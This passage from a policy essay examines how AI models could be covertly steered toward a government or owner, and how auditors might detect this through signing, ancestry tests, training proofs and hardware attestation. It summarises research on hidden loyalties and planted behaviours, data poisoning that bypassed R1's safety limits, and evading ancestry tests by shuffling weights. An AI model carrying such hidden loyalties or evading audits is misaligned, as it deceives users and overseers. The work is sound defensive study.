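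The objection is weaker for ordinary covert steering. An owner that wants to influence opinion abroad does not need a model that plans, and might install something close to AuditBench's slight preference for Russia in policy discussions. The owner might instead leave the weights unchanged and add an instruction, like the one added to Grok in May 2025. Searching a copy of the model would then find nothing, because the steering would not be in the weights.

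### Who should do the searching

Government agencies can demand more access than most researchers, and they have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation makes this argument about the United States, where the bodies best placed to examine leading models, including CAISI and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive branch.

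The executive branch also has power over the companies because it grants export licences for chips, enforces competition law and buys AI services. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Officials might never have to ask for a model that favours the government, because a company that depends on the government can guess what they would like. Officials who are given access to a model to check it could also use that access to influence it.

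Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security, and private firms try to tamper with leading models. These exercises could expose weaknesses a foreign intruder might use, but they would do little to expose a change the government itself had encouraged.

The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress and not the president, or to a similarly independent new body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both government models and the commercial ones that officials use, and would publish its results where possible. The foundation also urges independent researchers to start auditing commercial models now. It argues that companies might welcome these audits because they could then tell officials that nobody could insert a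 loyalty undetected. Lamerton and Roger's results show that no company could truthfully say this yet. Researchers who can only question the public version of a model also face the same limits as Anthropic's Team 4.

An evaluator that answers to Congress would still have little reason to protect users in other countries. A model that quietly favoured American foreign policy might suit Congress as well as the executive branch. China's regulators would likewise have little reason to object if a Chinese model favoured Beijing. Users in Brazil or India would need an auditor that answers to their own government, or to several governments with different interests. Foreign owners may refuse to give that auditor the access it needs.

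Auditors can also have models from different companies check one another's answers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes this on the assumption that one principal is unlikely to have corrupted every company's model. That assumption is reasonable for a rogue employee but weaker for a government with power over every AI company in its country, so the models should come from different countries as well.

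The auditing tools need the same independence. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments obtain them from a source other than the maker of the system being examined. The tools now often come from AI companies. A Claude model conducted the investigations in AuditBench, and Claude models judged the answers and inspected the training data for Lamerton and Roger. A regulator who suspected Anthropic would have to replace these models and measure the detection rates again.

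## Tracing where a model's weights came from

Searching a model's weights is useful only if auditors have the right weights. The copy they examine may differ from the one the public uses, or its maker may have built it on another company's model without telling anyone. Provenance, the verifiable record of where a model's weights came from and what was done to them, is meant to settle both questions.

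In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without telling customers that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by China's Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership.

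A hypothetical company in the Netherlands sells a study assistant to European schools. It downloaded DeepSeek's R1, paid a contractor in Canada to train the model further, and rents servers from a host in Ireland. A school worried about steering might ask four questions.

| Question | Method | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company start with the files DeepSeek released? | Hashes and signatures | DeepSeek, when it releases the model |
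| Did the contractor really build on R1? | Statistical comparison of weights | Whoever holds the contractor's weights |
| What data and training steps produced the model? | Saved checkpoints and partial re-computation | DeepSeek and the contractor, throughout training |
| Is the host running the approved model? | Attestation by secure hardware | The host and the chip maker |

### Hashes and signatures

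In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the maker's software calculates a hash, or short code, for every file in the release and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. The software then uses a private key, a secret number that only the maker should hold, to calculate a digital signature for the manifest.

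The Dutch company recalculates the hashes from its own download, compares them with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature with the maker's public key. If someone had changed even one of R1's 671 billion weights, the hash of the file containing it would no longer match. An intruder could write a new manifest with the new hash, but could not sign it without the maker's private key. The company must also confirm that the public key belongs to DeepSeek, usually through a certificate or a verified online identity.

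Signing takes few resources, and some large companies already do it. NVIDIA reports signing each model version under this standard. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, so several groups handle the files.

DeepSeek's signature stops being useful once the contractor starts training, because training changes the weights and therefore the hashes. The contractor can sign its own version and attach a statement that it started from R1, but that signature would prove only that the contractor made the statement, which could still be false.

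A valid signature proves where a model came from, but not that the model can be trusted. If DeepSeek signed R1, a successful check would show the Dutch company that it had received the weights DeepSeek released, including R1's political restrictions. The check would also succeed if an outsider had tampered with the training data, because the resulting weights would still be DeepSeek's genuine release. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's safety limits.

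Google (2025) argues for signing models because they are "an uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker could alter unnoticed. Signing helps protect against attackers who come between the maker and the user, but in covert steering the suspect is the maker, who holds the signing key. Signatures are of more limited help in investigating the maker. They let auditors in several countries confirm that they tested the same file, and they prevent the maker from later dismissing that file as a forgery.

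### Testing for a shared ancestor

To check the contractor's statement, the company can compare the contractor's weights with R1's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the order of the small calculating units in each layer of a language model. Each layer has thousands of these units, and they start with random weights, so their order has no meaning. Further training adjusts the units but normally leaves each one in its original position.

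The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in one is to every unit in the other. It then pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing should be random. The test measures the agreement with a rank correlation:

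r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of units. If four units pair in order, every difference is zero and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, so r is 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. The test converts each layer's correlation into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers.

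Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent as ordinary numbers. For unrelated models, the false-positive rate equals whatever threshold the tester chooses, provided that training treated all the units alike. A tester could therefore set the threshold at a billionth and still identify every related pair. However, many of the 69 pairs involve descendants of a single model, Meta's Llama 2, so they don't count as 69 separate successes.

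The test also worked on Llemma, one of the related models, even after further training on 37.5 percent as much data as Llama 2's original training used. Composer 2 would be a harder case. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind it came from Kimi, which would mean the later training used about three times as much computing as the original.

A dishonest contractor could defeat the test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs up the two models' units twice, using a different part of each layer each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling doesn't disrupt this agreement, because both parts must be rearranged in the same way for the model to keep working. This version no longer guarantees its false-positive rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked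 like chance, and it still flagged every related pair. It also worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

Cursor does not publish Composer's weights, so outsiders would have to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that asks the suspected parent and child the same questions and counts how often they agree. It does the same with unrelated control models. If the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than the best-matching control does, the test indicates that the two are related. The choice of controls matters because models trained on similar text will agree fairly often even if they are unrelated.

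Another method relies on the order of a model's training documents. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can show whether a model, or even a piece of text, came from a particular developer's model. They require substantial resources, and the developer must disclose at least part of its training order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. A developer accusing somebody of copying would gladly disclose this, but one suspected of steering might not.

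None of this settles whether a model might pick up another model's political habits by learning from its answers, a process called distillation. Distillation passes no weights between the two models, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately left it out of their test, which treats a model trained only this way as independent.

### What derived models inherit

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* warned of "censorship leakage", in which products built on DeepSeek's weights carry its restrictions to people who have never heard of DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that a restriction in the weights is copied along with them, while a filter on DeepSeek's servers affects only DeepSeek's own service. The Dutch company copied the weights, so it should expect to inherit such restrictions unless the contractor removed them.

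Distilled models are a separate case. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as harmful, then gave the same prompts to related models.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
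| Six smaller DeepSeek models | Distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Perplexity's R1-1776 | R1 with further training | 0% |

The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so any other model would probably score lower, but this selection cannot explain a fall from 100 percent to less than a third of 1 percent. Ko cites this study for the claim that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it", but these figures barely support it.

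A second experiment showed how easily the censorship could transfer to another model. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored its answers to 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only 10 added, the rate was 82 percent, or 98.5 percent if the 10 were flat refusals. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects. The model's scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only those would not have noticed.

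What a distilled model inherits therefore seems to depend on the topics of the teacher's answers. DeepSeek made its smaller models from about 800,000 examples, and if few of them concerned Chinese politics, there was little censorship to copy. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a newer result that fits this explanation. The San Francisco company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into another model for financial work, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The teacher refused or whitewashed sensitive subjects, but the student did not. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the student behaved like the American model it had started from.

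CTGT studied a single pairing and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. An owner who wanted it to transfer could mix a few political answers into the financial ones.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, built on Meta's Llama, refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The original Llama refused none of these. The researchers prefilled the model's reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics", collected the subjects it named, and then tested separately whether it refused them. Simply asking DeepSeek's model to list its forbidden topics had revealed almost none of them. On a model whose safety training was public, the prefilling method found about five sixths of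 the 36 forbidden topics.

The two studies are hard to reconcile, because Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only about 15 of 10,030 answers from the same model. Rager and colleagues counted a topic as forbidden if the model failed on at least half of six requests about it, so their method measures how many subjects the model avoids, not how often ordinary users meet a refusal. The way each group started the model's reasoning may also have affected the results. When Naseh and colleagues forced R1 itself to begin reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.86 percent of the prompts it had otherwise censored.

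### What further training removed

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove all of R1's censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them. The resulting model, R1-1776, refused none of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Lin describes other groups that removed much of the censorship by editing the weights most closely associated with it.

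R1-1776 refused less often than R1 but was not more accurate. Two OpenAI models compared its answers on a sample of 600 prompts with those R1 gave when forced to reason first. One judged R1 more accurate in 62.5 percent of cases and the other in 58 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce majorities this large. In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989, which a judge identified as false. Retraining had replaced a refusal with a false claim more flattering to the dissident, which is no more useful to a pupil writing an essay.

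The censorship could also come back when the model was compressed. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 in its original form and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits. The compressed version refused ten groups of sensitive topics, none of which the original refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

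This can happen without anyone intending it, and it could happen to the Dutch company. Its contractor might remove the censorship, its staff might test the result thoroughly, and the Irish host might then compress the model to save money. The staff would have tested only the contractor's file, so they would not know how the compressed version the schools received behaves.

### Proving how a model was trained

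Signatures and ancestry tests don't show what the contractor and DeepSeek did during training. Under one proposal, a developer would keep evidence of how it trained a model, which an auditor could check by repeating parts of the training.

The developer saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, at regular intervals. It also records which data it used between checkpoints, in what order and with what settings. It publishes a hash of each checkpoint and batch of data as training proceeds, so that it can't invent the record later. The auditor picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer trained on documents it left out of the record, the two should differ.

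The cost depends mainly on how much of the training the auditor repeats. Repeating 10 of 1,000 equal intervals requires about 1 percent of the original computing. A government can afford that, but the bill for a full-sized model is still large. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 671 billion weights takes about 1.3 terabytes of storage, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 1,300 terabytes. The files needed to resume training add more.

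Checking that 1 percent is much more likely to catch widespread cheating than narrow cheating. If the developer falsified 100 of the 1,000 intervals, the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 1 percent. In Anthropic's experiment, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and that many would easily fit in one interval.

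Exact repetition is also difficult, as Huawei's British inspectors found when they tried to rebuild its software. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor must accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change among them. The demonstrations have also been small. The 2021 paper that introduced "proof of learning", a version of this idea, tested it on image classifiers. A 2023 adaptation for language models used models with up to about 1 billion weights, and R1 is more than 600 times larger than those.

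The method works better for checking the Dutch company's contractor than for checking DeepSeek. The contractor's training might involve tens of thousands of examples and last a few days, so an auditor could repeat all of it. Checking the earlier stages would require DeepSeek to have saved the evidence while training R1 and to hand it over now. The school could therefore have a complete history of the Canadian work but no history of the Chinese work that introduced the restrictions.

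An auditor also has to examine the contents of a complete training history. If DeepSeek honestly recorded training on thousands of documents that favour Beijing, every interval of training the auditor repeated would match the record. The auditor would know what the model had learned from, but would still have to find the slanted documents and establish why somebody included them.

Sharif proposes a cheaper approach in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The developer would make a signed record of its training data without having to repeat any training. OpenSSF also plans to let its signatures include details of a model's training data and hardware. Such records would make a false statement easier to punish but would not stop a developer from making one.

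### Checking what the server runs

The school's last question is whether the host is running the model it claims to run. Behavioural tests can catch a substituted model by its answers, but they may miss small changes. Secure hardware offers more direct evidence of which model is running.

Some processors contain a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for that key. When the Irish host starts the study assistant, the protected area calculates hashes of the program and weights it loads. The school's software then sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the hashes, the random number and a new encryption key. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report.

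The school's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the version an auditor approved. It then encrypts each question with the key from the report, so only the protected area can decrypt it. Without this encryption, the host could use one machine to pass the checks and send the questions to another.

This would have exposed Perplexity's compressed version, because its hash differs from that of the original. Under Sharif's draft, makers would sign compressed weights as well as full-precision ones, and every answer would carry a signed record of the model. The report could also include the system prompt and filters, which matters because the same model can answer differently with different hosts. But the report covers only what the protected area loads. If the assistant searches the web before it answers, somebody could still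 bias the search results.

Attestation also shifts the user's trust to the chip maker, which could issue a certificate for a false report or leave a flaw in the protected area. The leading makers of these processors are American, so a European school checking a Chinese model would be relying on an American company. That may be a reasonable choice, but the school would still depend on a foreign company.

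### What open weights leave hidden

Supporters of open weights can point to most of the research above. Naseh, Rager, Zhu and their colleagues could do their work because companies had published the models. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Albergotti argues that CTGT's result weakens the case that Chinese models will spread Chinese political ideas, and notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of security back doors in the models.

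*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, accepts that people can inspect Chinese models, retrain them and run them on American machines, where nobody in Beijing can change them. But it says a local copy still repeats the Communist Party's talking points, including denials of the Tiananmen massacre. It adds that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, which would matter to a company selling to European schools.

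Both sides are partly right. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a fixed model to test, which the owner cannot alter after release. But it does not reveal the training data, and without the data an auditor who finds a slant will struggle to explain it. Rager and colleagues note that, for this reason, their method cannot tell deliberate training from accidental learning. Companies that build on open weights can keep their own training data secret too. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi, as undisclosed.

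A model that can be inspected may also never have been inspected. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The Dutch company should therefore do its own tests, in every language its pupils use. NIST's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that testing only in English could mislead a school with Chinese-speaking pupils.

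### Rules based on country of origin

In July 2026 the Trump administration was still debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Just Security suggests using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology and describes two precedents. The department could use these powers to bar American firms from hosting the models or sending data to Chinese services.

In June 2024 the department prohibited products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, reasoning that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and that this risk was unacceptable however well the software worked. A similar order could name Moonshot or DeepSeek. In January 2025 the department adopted a rule on connected vehicles that covers a category of technology if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied it. A similar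 rule could cover every Chinese model used for certain purposes.

Both approaches, like the TikTok sale law, apply without proof that an owner has steered anyone, but somebody must decide which models count as Chinese. The Dutch company's product uses weights that DeepSeek developed and a Canadian contractor then changed. Composer 2 is similarly hard to classify in the United States because Cursor did most of the training. A rule could set a threshold, such as half the total computing, but enforcing it would require training records, which developers seldom publish.

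Distillation makes a model's nationality even harder to define. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites research that placed three Chinese models at or near the top of a ranking of suspected distillation. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model would have if it were distilled from a Chinese model that had itself been distilled from an American one. An ancestry test based on weights would find no connection among the three models.

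A ban would also come too late for copies that people had already downloaded. Just Security therefore recommends that governments first test models, publish the results and develop common standards, so that any restriction is based on evidence. It considers a "built on a Chinese model" label meaningless without such tests. A school could still use the label to decide which political subjects to test first.

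The proposed standards would apply to both American and foreign models and would measure, among other things, "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Like CAISI's score, that measure would miss bias towards the US government, so a European regulator adopting the standards would need to widen it to include allied governments.
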